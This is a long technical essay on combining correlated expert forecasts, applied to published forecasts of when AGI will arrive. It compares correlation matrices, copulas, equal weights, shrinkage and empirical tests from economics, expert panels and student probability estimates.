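| Assumed errors | Weight on LEAP | Weight on Metaculus | Weight on AI Futures | Median (years) | 90% interval (years) | Chance within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 8.1 | 3.0 to 22 | 21% |
| Common error | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 8.6 | 1.8 to 42 | 29% |
| Two clusters | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 8.1 | 1.8 to 36 | 30% |
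| LEAP cluster only | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 6.4 | 1.6 to 26 | 39% |
| Metaculus–AI Futures cluster only | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 10.5 | 2.6 to 42 | 19% |
| Mostly shared | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 8.5 | 1.4 to 50 | 31% |

The two-cluster matrix seems the most defensible because the two forecasts in each cluster have obvious links. Its correlations are 0.75 between LEAP's two groups, 0.67 between Metaculus and AI Futures, and 0.23 or 0.24 across the clusters. With this matrix, the combined median is 8.1 years from December 2026, or about January 2035, with a 90% interval from 2028 to 2063.

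That median is almost the same as under independence because the effects of the two clusters' shared errors happen to nearly cancel. If only LEAP's groups share a cluster error, they get less weight and the median falls to 6.4 years. If only Metaculus and AI Futures share one, it rises to 10.5 years. LEAP's forecasts center on 22 years and the other two on about 2.8, so moving a tenth of the total weight from Metaculus and AI Futures to LEAP multiplies the median by about 1.23.

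The medians are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. If the decision maker gives that an 80% chance, as LEAP's median expert does, the overall median in the two-cluster case is 10.9 years instead of 8.1. She can ignore the part of the normal curve beyond 2100, since it contains at most about 2% of the probability in any row.

Under the two-cluster matrix, the posterior standard deviation is 0.91 log years. Adding unlimited forecasters to the two existing clusters would reduce it only to 0.85. Adding just two sources from a new cluster would reduce it to 0.82, if they were as accurate as LEAP's pair and shared only the common error with everyone else. Clemen and Winkler found the same pattern for dependent sources.

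#### Larger errors in one cluster

The four error variances are nearly equal, which may give LEAP too much weight. Surveys may adjust too slowly to new evidence, and both LEAP groups would share that error. To allow for this, the decision maker could add 1.0 to the variance of LEAP's cluster error, which raises the standard deviation of each LEAP estimate from 1.20 to 1.56. In the two-cluster case, LEAP's weight then falls to 0.34 and the median to 5.6 years, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 29 years.

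If she instead adds 1.0 to the cluster error of Metaculus and AI Futures, because both may be overreacting to recent progress, LEAP's weight rises to 0.69 and the median becomes 11.5 years, with an interval of 2.3 to 58 years. These two medians differ by a factor of two, more than any two medians in the table. So her opinion about which cluster is more reliable can change the median more than her opinion about the correlations.

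#### A prior from the outside view

Laplace's rule of succession, counting from 1956, can give an informative prior. Conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, the prior's median is 24 years and its quartiles are about 10 and 44 years. A log-normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.07 on the log scale roughly fits those figures.

With this prior, the combined median is 10.7 years if the errors are independent and 12.8 years in the two-cluster case. Under a flat prior, both medians were 8.1 years. The clusters still balance, but the correlation within them makes the forecasts less informative as a whole, so the prior's weight rises from 0.25 to 0.42. A decision maker with a strong outside view therefore needs to consider the overall amount of correlation even if she only wants a median.

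#### A copula version

*Copula Models for Aggregating Expert Opinions* uses Frank's copula, which requires every pair of errors to have the same dependence. Suppose the errors keep the assumed standard deviations and normal marginals, and every pair has a concordance probability of two thirds. That probability corresponds to a correlation of 0.5 in the normal model.

| Version | Median (years) | 90% interval (years) |
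|---|---|---|
| Normal model, every correlation 0.5 | 9.2 | 1.9 to 46 |
| Frank's copula, errors as estimate minus truth | 11 | 1.8 to 43 |
| Frank's copula, errors as truth minus estimate | 8.5 | 1.7 to 44 |

The intervals barely differ, but the median changes by more than two years when the decision maker reverses the sign of the errors. With four sources, Frank's copula treats the two tails differently, so a decision maker who has no reason to do so should prefer the Gaussian copula.

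Taking the sources' stated spreads at face value, as Jouini and Clemen's model does, changes the result more. Superforecasters have no stated spread, so this calculation must exclude them. With log-normal forecasts, a Gaussian copula and the correlations of the two-cluster case, the three remaining sources get weights of 0.73, 0.28 and almost exactly zero. The combined median is 14 years, with an interval of 4.0 to 48 years. With the assumed standard deviations, the same three sources would give a median of 7.6 years.

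The experts have this much influence because their stated quartiles are relatively close together, but there is little evidence to justify it. The stated spread for AI Futures is also for an easier milestone than AGI. The 14-year median therefore results mostly from accepting each source's stated precision.

#### What holds under every matrix

In all these calculations for the published forecasts, the combined median is between 5.6 and 14 years away, or from mid-2032 to late 2040. It is always later than Metaculus's median and earlier than LEAP's. Negative weights could put it outside the range of the individual medians, but none of the matrices here produces a negative weight large enough to do so.

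With a flat prior, every version with correlated errors has a 90% interval whose upper end is more than ten times its lower end. Every one of these intervals includes both 2031 and 2046, so a planner has reason to prepare for AGI arriving on either date, whichever of these matrices she prefers.

The chance of AGI within five years is much less stable. It is 46% when LEAP's cluster error is larger and 9% when the sources' stated spreads determine the weights. A planner whose decision depends on whether that chance is above 25% cannot rely on the forecasts alone and needs to defend her assumptions about the sources' errors.

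## What a wrong correlation matrix does to the result

The decision maker has to guess the correlations, and the normal model gives no warning if her guess is wrong. Write Σ̂ for the matrix she assumes and Σ for the one that really generated the errors. Her weights come from the assumed matrix:

$$\hat w = \frac{\hat\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1}}{\mathbf{1}'\hat\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1}}$$

So does the variance she reports, while the true variance of her combined estimate depends on her weights and the real matrix:

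$$v_{\text{reported}} = \hat w'\hat\Sigma\hat w = \frac{1}{\mathbf{1}'\hat\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1}}, \qquad v_{\text{true}} = \hat w'\Sigma\hat w$$

A wrong correlation matrix can give the forecasts the wrong weights, which puts the median in the wrong place. It can also make the reported variance smaller than the true one, which makes the interval too narrow. Either problem can occur without the other.

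### Right weights, wrong interval

Suppose three equally accurate sources have errors with a correlation of 0.6, and the decision maker assumes they are independent. She correctly gives each source a weight of one third, but she reports a variance of σ²/3, and the true variance is 2.2 times as large. Her 90% interval extends 1.645 reported standard deviations on either side of the median. That equals 1.11 true standard deviations, so the interval has a 73% chance of containing the true date. With ten sources, the true variance is 6.4 times the reported one, and the chance is 48%.

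A smaller mistake does much less harm. The students in Clemen and Reilly's pilot study misjudged correlations by 0.24 on average, so the last column of the table assumes 0.36 instead of 0.6.

| Number of sources | Coverage of a 90% interval, assuming 0 | Coverage, assuming 0.36 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 85% |
| 5 | 63% | 84% |
| 10 | 48% | 82% |
| 100 | 17% | 80% |

Any positive assumed correlation keeps the reported variance from shrinking toward zero as the number of sources grows, so a decision maker who is unsure of ρ should at least assume a value above zero. If she makes the opposite mistake and assumes 0.6 for three independent sources, her interval covers the truth 98.5% of the time and is about 1.5 times as wide in log years as it needs to be. For most planners, an interval that is too wide is probably less harmful than one that is too narrow.

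In the three-source example with medians of 24, 7 and 4 years, assuming independence gives an interval of 4.1 to 18.7 years. If every correlation is really 0.6, this is only a 73% interval.

### A small loss and a large shift

Suppose the platform and the insiders have a correlation of 0.8 with each other and 0.2 with the survey, but the decision maker treats all three pairs as equally correlated. She takes the simple average, which has a true error variance of 0.384. The best weights would give 0.367, so her mistake raises the variance by about 5%. If she assumes a correlation of 0.4, the average of the three true correlations, the variance she reports is exactly right. But her median is 8.8 years, while the best weights would give 10.7.

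To see how both can hold, write w for the best weights and v for the variance they achieve. Then

$$\hat w'\Sigma\hat w = v + (\hat w-w)'\,\Sigma\,(\hat w-w)$$

There is no cross term because, at the best weights, every source's error has the same covariance with the combined error. The last term is the variance of the difference between the two combined estimates. Here it is 0.017, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.13 log years, so before hearing any forecasts she should expect the two medians to differ by about 14%. They differ by 0.20 log years, or 22%, because the survey is unusually far from the other two sources.

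Both differences are small compared with the posterior standard deviation of 0.61. The variances of independent errors add, so an extra error of 0.13 raises it only to 0.62. The 5% is an average over all the forecasts the sources might have made, whereas the shift in the median is specific to the forecasts they did make. A planner may still care about the shift, since it raises the chance of AGI within five years from 10% to 18%.

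The loss from using equal weights is even smaller if the sources share a large common error. A common error doesn't change the best weights, but Elliott (2011) proved in *Forecast Combination when Outcomes are Difficult to Predict* that it reduces the percentage loss from using equal weights instead. He simulated three forecasts whose best weights were 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125. When the common error had a standard deviation of 1, equal weights had a mean squared error 26% higher than weights estimated from past errors. At a standard deviation of 3 it was 2% higher, and from 4 upward equal weights did better. In the AGI example, an additional common error with a standard deviation of 0.8 would reduce the loss from 5% to under 2% and leave the two medians at 10.7 and 8.8 years.

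Equal weights can also do only limited harm. Elliott (2011), in *Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts*, considered equally accurate sources where no correlation or optimal weight is negative. Compared with optimal weights, equal weights then raise the error variance by at most 11% for three sources and 25% for four. The increase is largest when the optimal weights fall entirely on two sources whose errors are uncorrelated. If those two sources' errors instead have a correlation of 0.4, the increase with three sources is under 5%.

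He also showed that equal weights are exactly right whenever every row of Σ has the same sum. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works*, call this condition the "Golden Criterion". Two clusters of the same size satisfy it if their variances and correlations match. The two-cluster matrix for the published AGI forecasts nearly satisfies it.

For those four forecasts, a wrong matrix usually does more damage to the interval than to the weights:

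| Assumed matrix | Real matrix | Reported standard deviation | True standard deviation | Coverage of a 90% interval | Extra variance from wrong weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Two clusters | 0.62 | 0.91 | 73% | 0.1% |
| Two clusters | Mostly shared | 0.91 | 1.08 | 83% | 0.1% |
| Two clusters | Two clusters, larger LEAP error | 0.91 | 1.05 | 85% | 9% |
| Mostly shared | Independent | 1.08 | 0.63 | Over 99% | 3% |

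In the third row, surveys adjust too slowly to new evidence. This is the only case where the weights matter much, and the mistake is more about LEAP's accuracy than about how its errors correlate with those of the other forecasts.

### Unstable weights at high correlations

Elliott's limits exclude negative weights, which allow much larger mistakes. Suppose a survey gives 24 years, a platform gives 7, and their errors have a correlation of 0.95. If the decision maker thinks the platform's error standard deviation is 10% larger than the survey's, the survey gets a weight of 1.375 and the combined median is 38 years. If she thinks the survey's standard deviation is 10% larger, the survey gets a weight of −0.375 and the median is 4.4 years. Radchenko and colleagues trace this to a discontinuity where the two variances are equal and the correlation is 1. Close to that point, tiny changes in the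 inputs can flip the signs of the weights.

The formula uses the inverse of Σ, and *Learning from Forecast Errors* (2020) shows that the error in that inverse limits the error in the weights. For two sources with fixed variances, every entry of the inverse contains the factor 1/(1 − ρ²). Raising ρ from 0.90 to 0.95 nearly doubles this factor, so a small error in a high correlation causes a large error in the inverse.

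Winkler and Clemen (1992), in *Sensitivity of Weights in Combining Forecasts*, studied this instability when forecasters estimate Σ from past errors. They examined the sampling distribution of the weights, meaning how much the weights would vary from one set of past errors to another. For two sources and T past outcomes, the variance of an estimated weight is approximately

$$\mathrm{var}(\hat w_A) \approx \frac{v}{T\,\mathrm{var}(x_A-x_B)} = \frac{1+\rho}{4T(1-\rho)}$$

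where the second expression applies if the sources are equally accurate. Both weights should then be 0.5. With 20 past outcomes, the estimated weight has a standard deviation of 0.22 at ρ = 0.6 and 0.49 at ρ = 0.9. In the second case, there is about a 30% chance that one of the two weights will come out negative.

In an extreme example from Clemen and Winkler, four forecasts of growth in US output ranged from 3.3% to 8.5%, and actual growth was 6.8%. The weights for combining the forecasts were estimated from only five earlier sets of errors. They ranged from −2.4 to 3.4 and produced a combined forecast of −9.0%.

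On average, noisy weights do less harm than this suggests. They add about v/T to the error variance whatever the correlation, because highly correlated sources usually agree, and the weights hardly matter when two forecasts are nearly identical. The harm is greater when the sources disagree, as AGI sources do. With medians of 24 and 7 years, a weight that is off by 0.49 changes the combined median by a factor of 1.8.

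Schmittlein, Kim and Morrison (1990) pointed out that Winkler's formula is optimal only if the decision maker knows the variances and covariances. They worked out how the best rule differs when she has to estimate them, and proposed a heuristic for choosing which ones to estimate. With two sources, estimating the weights from T past outcomes adds about v/T to the error variance, where v is the error variance under the optimal weights. Equal weights add (w_A − ½)² times the variance of the difference between the forecasts, where w_A is source A's optimal weight. If the correlation is 0.7, estimated weights need about 15 past outcomes to beat equal weights when one source's error standard deviation is 20% larger than the other's, and about 56 when it is 10% larger.

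For AGI, the decision maker can only set the weights by judgment. In the first case, her weights would have to be about as accurate as weights estimated from 15 outcomes to improve on a simple average. That might be realistic when one source has obviously copied another, but it seems too much to expect when she is choosing between correlations of 0.6 and 0.7.

### Trimming negative weights

Setting negative weights to zero makes the result more stable but biases it if the right weight is negative. Radchenko and colleagues give an example with three forecasts whose error variances are 1, 3 and 5 and whose correlations are all 0.9. The best weights are about 1.6, −0.2 and −0.4. The table shows the error variance that those weights and two trimmed versions produce if the true correlations are 0.9 and if they are 0.6.

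| Weights | True variance if ρ = 0.9 | True variance if ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrimmed (1.6, −0.2, −0.4) | 0.46 | 1.52 |
| Trimmed at −0.1 (1.2, −0.1, −0.1) | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Trimmed at zero (1, 0, 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Trimming at zero more than doubles the error variance if the decision maker was right about the correlations, and reduces it by about a third if she was wrong. Trimming at −0.1 reduces it just as much if she was wrong and increases it less if she was right.

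Radchenko and colleagues proved that, under fairly general conditions for two forecasts, the best cut-off equals the true best weight. In one of their simulations, the best weight was −0.29 and the best cut-off was −0.26. Zero is therefore the right cut-off only if the source's best weight is zero, and someone who knew the best weight could use it without trimming.

Trimming also amounts to changing the matrix. *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* (2025) explains that forbidding negative weights gives the same answer as lowering the variances and covariances of the sources that would have received them. For the earlier pair of sources, with error standard deviations of 0.6 and 1.0 and a correlation of 0.8, trimming the second source's weight from −0.3 to zero is equivalent to assuming that its standard deviation is 0.87 and the correlation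 is 0.69. If the decision maker finds those figures more believable than her original ones, she should put them in Σ̂ and will have no need to trim. The six matrices for the published AGI forecasts give only positive weights, so trimming would not change any of those results.

### A check that needs no outcome

Even without knowing when AGI will arrive, the decision maker can check whether the sources disagree about as much as her matrix implies. She can use Q from the normal model, which measures how far the estimates lie from their combined value m, given Σ̂.

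If Σ̂ is right and the errors are normal, one can turn the n errors into n independent standard normal variables, whose squares add up to a chi-square variable with n degrees of freedom. Replacing the unknown date with the fitted value m removes one degree of freedom, so Q has a chi-square distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom and a mean of n − 1, whatever the true date. A Q much larger than n − 1 means that the sources disagree more than expected under Σ̂. For three sources, the p-value, or the chance of at least this much disagreement if the matrix is right, is e^(−Q/2).

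For the forecasts of 24, 7 and 4 years, each with an error standard deviation of 0.8, the results are:

| Assumed correlations | Q | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| All 0 | 2.6 | 0.27 |
| All 0.6 | 6.6 | 0.04 |
| Platform and insiders 0.8, survey 0.2 with each | 3.6 | 0.16 |

The equal correlations of 0.6 look doubtful. The clustered matrix does better because it allows the survey to differ from the other two.

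Of the three assumptions, independence passes the check most easily, even though it is the least believable and gives the narrowest interval. When all the sources have the same standard deviation σ and correlation ρ, Q is the sum of the squared deviations from the average divided by σ²(1 − ρ). The check therefore tests only that product and cannot separate σ from ρ. Q would equal its average of 2 with a standard deviation of 0.92 and no correlation, or with a standard deviation of 1.45 and a correlation of 0.6. The first pair gives a 90% interval of 3.7 to 21 years, and the second gives 1.1 to 67 years. A decision maker whose matrix fails the check should therefore consider raising the variances before she lowers the correlations.

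With so few sources, the check also misses most mistakes. If the real value of σ²(1 − ρ) were twice the assumed one, the check would give a p-value below 0.05 only 22% of the time with three sources.

More importantly, the check cannot detect an error common to every source. Such an error moves all the forecasts by the same amount in log years, so the differences between them don't change, and neither does Q. In Elliott's model, the common error is the part of the outcome that nobody could have forecast. The forecasts may be spread evenly around the best forecast anyone could have made and still all miss in the same direction. Adding a common error with a standard deviation of 1.0 to the clustered matrix would widen the 90% interval from 4.0–29 years to 1.6–73 years, but Q would still be 3.6.

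The four published AGI forecasts pass the check under all six matrices. Q ranges from 2.6 to 5.6, compared with an expected 3, and the p-values range from 0.13 to 0.47. This is weak support, because the forecasts' spread was one reason for choosing an error standard deviation of 1.2.

### Priors on Σ, shrinkage and averaging

A Bayesian who doubts her correlation matrix can model that doubt in three main ways. The table applies each one to the four published forecasts, starting from the two-cluster matrix.

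| Treatment of Σ | Median (years) | 90% interval (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Two-cluster matrix, treated as known | 8.1 | 1.8 to 36 |
| Inverted Wishart prior, α = 20 | 8.1 | 1.5 to 43 |
| Inverted Wishart prior, α = 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 to 77 |
| Correlations moved halfway to their average | 8.3 | 1.9 to 37 |
| Average over the six matrices | 8.2 | 1.7 to 40 |

The inverted Wishart prior has the largest effect, because its t distribution has heavier tails and disagreement among the forecasts scales up the variance. With α = 5, about 5% of the curve falls after 2100. The inputs assume AGI arrives before then, and cutting the curve off at 2100 narrows the interval to 0.8 to 42 years and lowers the median to 7.5 years. The result therefore depends a good deal on α, and the forecasts provide almost no information for choosing it.

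This prior also responds only to disagreement among the sources. If all four gave the same date, Q would be zero and the variance would not be scaled up, although the tails would still be heavier than normal. One would expect sources that share a mistake to agree closely, so the prior might give the decision maker little extra protection against a shared mistake.

Shrinkage moves the assumed matrix toward a simpler one, usually one with equal correlations. In the three-source example, moving the clustered correlations halfway to their average of 0.4 lowers the median from 10.7 to 9.9 years. The interval shifts from 4.0–29 to 3.6–27 years, with little change in width. Shrinkage therefore helps stabilize the weights but does little to reduce overconfidence.

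The decision maker can also shrink the weights directly. *A Forecast Combination Framework for Hierarchical and Grouped Time Series Reconciliation* (2026) describes both options, shrinking the matrix toward a single common factor and the weights toward a simple average. Because the loss grows with the square of the distance from the best weights, moving halfway to equal weights causes only a quarter of the loss of moving all the way. In the three-source example, weights halfway between the clustered and equal ones would raise the error variance by about 1% if the clustered matrix is right, and by less than half a percent if every correlation is 0.6. The combined median would be 9.7 years. This looks like a good compromise for someone who can't decide between those two matrices.

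Deciding how far to shrink is harder. Feng and colleagues derive a formula for the best mixture of optimal and equal weights, but it uses the forecasts' past errors. Clemen and Winkler suggest another target that may suit AGI better. They note that a decision maker might treat forecasters as interchangeable only within a type, such as econometric models or human judges. She could then shrink LEAP's two groups toward each other without making them more like Metaculus or AI Futures.

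The last row of the table comes from averaging over the six matrices. The decision maker gives each matrix a prior probability, here one sixth, and multiplies it by the probability density of the observed differences among the forecasts under that matrix. After rescaling, the mostly shared matrix has a probability of 37%, the two-cluster matrix 25% and independence 6%. Matrices with strong clusters gain probability because LEAP's two groups almost agree and the other two forecasts are also fairly close together. The combined posterior is a mixture of the six separate ones and is only slightly wider than the two-cluster result because the six intervals overlap heavily.

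Averaging cannot help her choose between matrices that differ only in the size of the common error. The differences among the forecasts have the same density under each of these matrices, so with a flat prior on the date, the forecasts do not change the probabilities she gives the matrices. An extra common error with a standard deviation of 0.8 would widen the two-cluster interval to between 1.1 and 60 years. If she gives such an error a 50% probability before hearing the four forecasts, she will still give it 50% afterwards.

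## Evidence from forecasts whose outcomes are known

The AGI forecasts cannot reveal an error that all their sources share, so evidence that modeling dependence is worthwhile has to come from forecasts whose outcomes are known. Researchers have tested models of dependence, or similar ones, on economic forecasts, quiz answers and the judgments of technical experts. Such a model can give the sources better weights or the combined forecast a more realistic spread, but several of the tests could detect only better weights.

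### How often experts err together

Kallen and Cooke studied expert panels run by the Delft University of Technology. Each panel answered some questions whose answers the researchers knew. For 26 panels, Kallen and Cooke recorded whether each expert's median was above or below the truth, and tested whether independent experts could have produced the pattern. They rejected independence in 12 of the 26, and thought this might be weaker evidence of dependence than many people would have expected.

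The result may depend more on the length of the tests than on the experts. Independence failed in 12 of the 14 panels with at least 14 test questions, and in none of the 12 panels with fewer. The short tests probably missed real dependence. One clear exception is the panel of investment managers who forecast Dutch office rents, which showed no detectable dependence over 31 questions.

The eight experts on the nuclear safety panel made correlated errors. All eight were too low on 8 of the 23 questions. Individually, they were too low on between 52% and 83% of the questions. Independent experts with those rates would all be too low on fewer than one question in 23.

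### The copula model on expert panels

Kallen and Cooke then applied Jouini and Clemen's copula model to these two panels and compared it with an equally weighted average of the experts' distributions. The calibration score is a p-value, so a score near zero means the stated probabilities fit the outcomes badly. The information score is higher for narrower distributions.

| Panel | Average correlation | Calibration, copula | Calibration, equal weights | Information, copula | Information, equal weights |
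|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safety | 0.55 | 0.0001 | 0.15 | 2.53 | 0.89 |
| Office rents | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 1.38 | 0.21 |

In both cases the copula model produced much narrower distributions, and the true values fell outside them too often. This happened even though Kallen and Cooke had estimated the correlations from the same questions they used for scoring, which should have helped the model. For office rents, the copula model had a slightly higher product of the two scores than equal weights (0.028 to 0.025), but only because its distributions were so narrow.

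Any overconfidence among the experts carries over to the result, because the model uses their distributions as stated. Kallen and Cooke expected a Gaussian copula to do better.

Save ran a larger test on 548 questions from 47 expert studies. For each question, he used the other questions in the same study to fit the models that learn from past answers, then predicted the answer to the one he had left out. The table gives the average gap between each method's cumulative probabilities and the observed frequencies.

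| Method | Average calibration gap |
|---|---|
| Save's model, with bias correction | 0.018 |
| Equally weighted average | 0.028 |
| Average weighted by past performance | 0.032 |
| Product of the densities | 0.047 |
| Jouini and Clemen's copula model | 0.079 |

The copula model did worse than the plain product, which ignores dependence. Save describes the model's distributions as underconfident, whereas those in Kallen and Cooke's test were too narrow. The model was therefore poorly calibrated in both tests, but in opposite directions.

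### Correcting bias helped more

Save's own model estimates the distribution of each expert's relative errors and uses it to correct for consistent over- or underestimation and for over- or underconfidence. It also drops about two experts per study because their relative errors depend on the size of the true value. A copula can then combine the corrected forecasts.

He tested the copulas separately by comparing how probable the errors on the held-out question were under each copula and under independence. A fitted Frank copula did better than independence on 44.4% of the held-out questions and worse on 55.6%. Independence is a special case of Frank's copula, so the losses suggest that the fit was picking up noise. A Gaussian copula that modeled only strong links and had a prior favoring weak dependence did better on 38.6%, did worse on 24.4%, and made no difference on the rest.

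Even this advantage nearly disappeared in the complete model, where assuming independence gave similar accuracy and calibration to using the Gaussian copula. Save concluded that the improvement came from correcting systematic bias, not from modeling dependence. He chose the winning version partly because of how it performed on these same studies, so its lead over the other methods may be smaller on new data.

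He offers two explanations for the weak effect of dependence. Dependence may not matter much for the predictions, or it may matter but be too hard to estimate from the available data. Studies of this kind often have fewer than 15 test questions, so he cannot tell from his results which explanation is right.

### Eighty-five students and 180 statements

Dependence mattered more in a test with many forecasters and a long record. In *Bayesian combination of correlated subjective probability estimates*, Trick, Jäkel and Rothkopf (2026) used 85 students' estimates of the probability that each of 180 statements was true. Their model assumes that each estimate depends on the student's skill and the statement's difficulty. Difficulty makes the estimates correlated, because most people misjudge the same misleading statements. For example, most students were confident that English was the official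 language of the United States, which was false at the time.

For each statement, the researchers used the answers to the other 179 to predict whether it was true. They scored the predictions with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false), so lower scores are better.

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Model with correlated forecasters | 0.118 |
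| Best method based on averaging | 0.125 |
| Best model with independent forecasters | 0.141 |

The models that assumed independence gave probabilities close to 0 or 1 for nearly every statement, including those they got wrong. The average correlation between two students was only about 0.3, but by the formula for equally correlated sources, 85 students with that correlation are equivalent to 85/(1 + 84 × 0.3), or about 3.2, independent forecasters, rather than the 85 that these models counted.

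The gain over the best averaging method was much smaller, because an average doesn't become more extreme as more people agree. Trick and colleagues point out that their model cannot represent subgroups with their own correlations. The model would therefore miss the clusters that matter most among AGI forecasts.

### When two weather forecasts agree

Weather forecasts provide direct evidence on how much agreement between forecasters should count. *Unanimity and Compromise Among Probability Forecasters* (1990) examines whether a decision maker should adopt a probability on which two forecasters agree, a rule known as the unanimity principle. It fits several Bayesian models to a large set of weather forecasts and tests how well they reproduce the pattern in the data.

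When two equally accurate forecasters both say 70% and everyone started from even odds, the log-odds model's combined forecast depends on how correlated their errors are. It is 84% if the errors are independent, as in the earlier example, 76% if the correlation is 0.5, and 70% only if the correlation is 1. A weather service with a long enough record could choose between these answers by counting how often it rained when both forecasts were 70%, without knowing what the forecasters had read, but nobody can do that for AGI.

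### The case for simple averages

Economic forecasters have long found that a simple average is hard to beat. Soule (2019), in *Forecast Combination with Multiple Models and Expert Correlations*, calls this the forecast combination puzzle because theory favors weights based on skill and correlation. Averaging also has practical support, because forecasters generally regarded the Blue Chip consensus forecasts of the US economy, published since 1976, as among the most accurate (Clemen 1989).

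Clemen and Winkler tested the normal model directly in 1986, on forecasts of growth in US output from four econometric models. The forecasts covered 1971 to 1982, with two measures of output at four horizons, for eight cases in all. For each forecast, they estimated the full covariance matrix from the previous 20 sets of errors. In seven of the eight cases, the combined forecast's mean squared error was 8% to 60% larger than the simple average's. The table gives the shortest and longest horizons.

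| Growth forecast | Simple average | Normal model, independent errors | Normal model, full matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal, one quarter ahead | 18.2 | 18.4 | 25.3 |
| Nominal, four quarters ahead | 47.9 | 50.9 | 76.5 |
| Real, one quarter ahead | 11.3 | 11.2 | 13.7 |
| Real, four quarters ahead | 22.3 | 23.4 | 31.0 |

Estimated weights are least stable when sources are highly correlated, as these were. The errors were certainly not independent, but treating them as independent removed most of the harm because the data could not support a more realistic model.

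Winkler and Makridakis (1983), in *The Combination of Forecasts*, compared five ways of estimating weights and found that two were more accurate overall than a simple average. But anyone using this result has to know which procedure will work on the next set of forecasts.

### One assumed correlation instead of many estimates

As a compromise, Soule estimated each forecaster's accuracy from past errors but assumed a correlation of 0.3 between every pair. He then calculated the weights from the resulting covariance matrix.

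He tested the method on quarterly forecasts of seven economic indicators in 15 countries, and on students' numerical estimates from psychology experiments, such as the wealth of people on the Forbes list. He used between 4 and 20 past outcomes to judge accuracy, depending on the data set.

| Data | Series in which the method beat the simple average | Individual forecasts in which it did |
|---|---|---|
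| Economic forecasts | 57–71% | 52–55% |
| Student estimates | 53–70% | 56–61% |

The improvement was statistically significant but small for any one economic forecast. Soule, Grushka-Cockayne and Merrick extended the method in *A Heuristic for Combining Correlated Experts When There Are Few Data* (2024), which derives the best form for the common correlation and gives Bayesian estimators for it. Their version also outperformed the alternatives on economic and experimental forecasts with little historical data.

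The value 0.3 was far from the true correlations, which were typically between 0.8 and 0.95 in the economic data and between 0.4 and 0.6 among the students. An example suggests why using 0.3 still helped. Suppose there are ten forecasters, and the errors of each pair have a correlation of 0.85. One forecaster has an error variance of 0.5, and the other nine have a variance of 1.

| Correlation used to set the weights | Weight on the best forecaster | Weight on each of the others | True error variance |
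|---|---|---|---|
| None (simple average) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.82 |
| 0 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.78 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.69 |
| 0.85 | 1.61 | −0.07 | 0.44 |

Assuming a correlation of 0.3 captures about a third of the possible gain and keeps every weight positive. Using the true correlation gives better weights in theory, but those weights depend on knowing exactly how accurate each forecaster is, and we cannot learn that from a handful of past errors.

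Soule scored only the accuracy of the central forecast, so his figure doesn't show which correlation to use for the spread. If ten equally accurate forecasters had a correlation of 0.85 and the decision maker assumed 0.3, her 90% interval would contain the truth only 72% of the time. She may therefore want a low correlation for choosing weights and a higher one for calculating the spread. A strict Bayesian would object to using two matrices for one problem, and could get a similar effect from a single matrix with a large common error.

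The method also depends on knowing which forecasters are accurate, and there is no ranking by past accuracy for AGI. Soule found that the method usually gave most of the weight to the five forecasters with the best records, and that a plain average of those five did about as well.

### The Bayesian reply

A supporter of the supra-Bayesian approach can accept all these results and still deny that they favor averaging over Bayes' theorem. A simple average is itself the normal model's answer for interchangeable forecasters, and Clemen and Winkler's prior on Σ covers the cases in between. If Σ₀ treats the forecasters as interchangeable and Σ̂ is the matrix estimated from n past sets of errors, the updated matrix is

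$$\Sigma^* = \left[\frac{\alpha\,\Sigma_0^{-1}+n\,\hat\Sigma^{-1}}{\alpha+n}\right]^{-1}$$

As before, α is the equivalent prior sample size. Suppose five past outcomes give estimated error variances of 0.5 for source A and 1.0 for source B, and an estimated error correlation of 0.9. Those estimates alone give weights of 1.60 for A and −0.60 for B. With a prior variance of 0.75, a prior correlation of 0.7 and α = 5, the weights become 1.16 and −0.16. With α = 20 they are 0.80 and 0.20, and as α grows they approach one half each.

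On this view, the 20 observations in the economic tests were too few to justify departing from a sensible prior. Clemen and Winkler's Bayesian model, which used a prior correlation of 0.7, was among the three best methods in their study, along with the simple average and the normal model with independent errors.

The reply seems right about the weights. But if the best Bayesian answer is close to an average, a planner who wants only a median loses little by using the average instead. For the four AGI forecasts, a simple average in log years gives 7.6 years, and the two-cluster matrix gives 8.1.

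The average alone does not determine the spread. Under the assumed error variances, its 90% interval is 2.8 to 21 years if the errors are independent and 1.7 to 34 years under the two-cluster matrix. A planner who uses the average still has to choose between intervals like these, or leave that choice to her readers by reporting no interval.

### Why the results differ

The measured benefit of modeling correlation depends heavily on what the correlated model is compared with. Trick and colleagues compared one with models that multiply 85 opinions as if they were independent, and wrongly assuming independence causes large errors when opinions are multiplied. Clemen and Winkler compared a correlated model with an average, which is far less sensitive to that mistake.

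The results also depend on how the forecasts were scored. The economic tests scored only central forecasts, so a method could improve its score only by choosing better weights. A model that accounted for an error common to every source would score no better, since such an error leaves the best weights unchanged. Brier scores and calibration scores do penalize overconfidence, but on the Delft panels the experts' individual biases seem to have mattered more than the dependence between experts.

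The amount of data per estimate also varied widely. The nuclear safety panel had eight experts, and their 28 pairwise correlations had to be estimated from only 23 test questions. Trick and colleagues had 15,300 answers to 180 statements, and their model explained all the correlations by the difficulty of the statements. Save's cautious copula and Soule's fixed correlation also relied less on the data than more flexible versions did, which is why they worked better.

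The correlations in these studies came from past errors or from a single assumed value. No decision maker in these tests judged each correlation from what she knew about the forecasters' shared evidence, which is the only method available for AGI. The studies therefore don't show whether good judgment would do better or worse than estimates from 20 outcomes.

### What carries over to AGI

The warning against multiplying forecasts as if they were independent carries over best to AGI timelines. It holds even without a precise estimate of the correlation, and the danger grows with the number of forecasts. A planner who multiplied 85 published AGI forecasts together would probably get a very narrow distribution around a date that reflected their shared assumptions.

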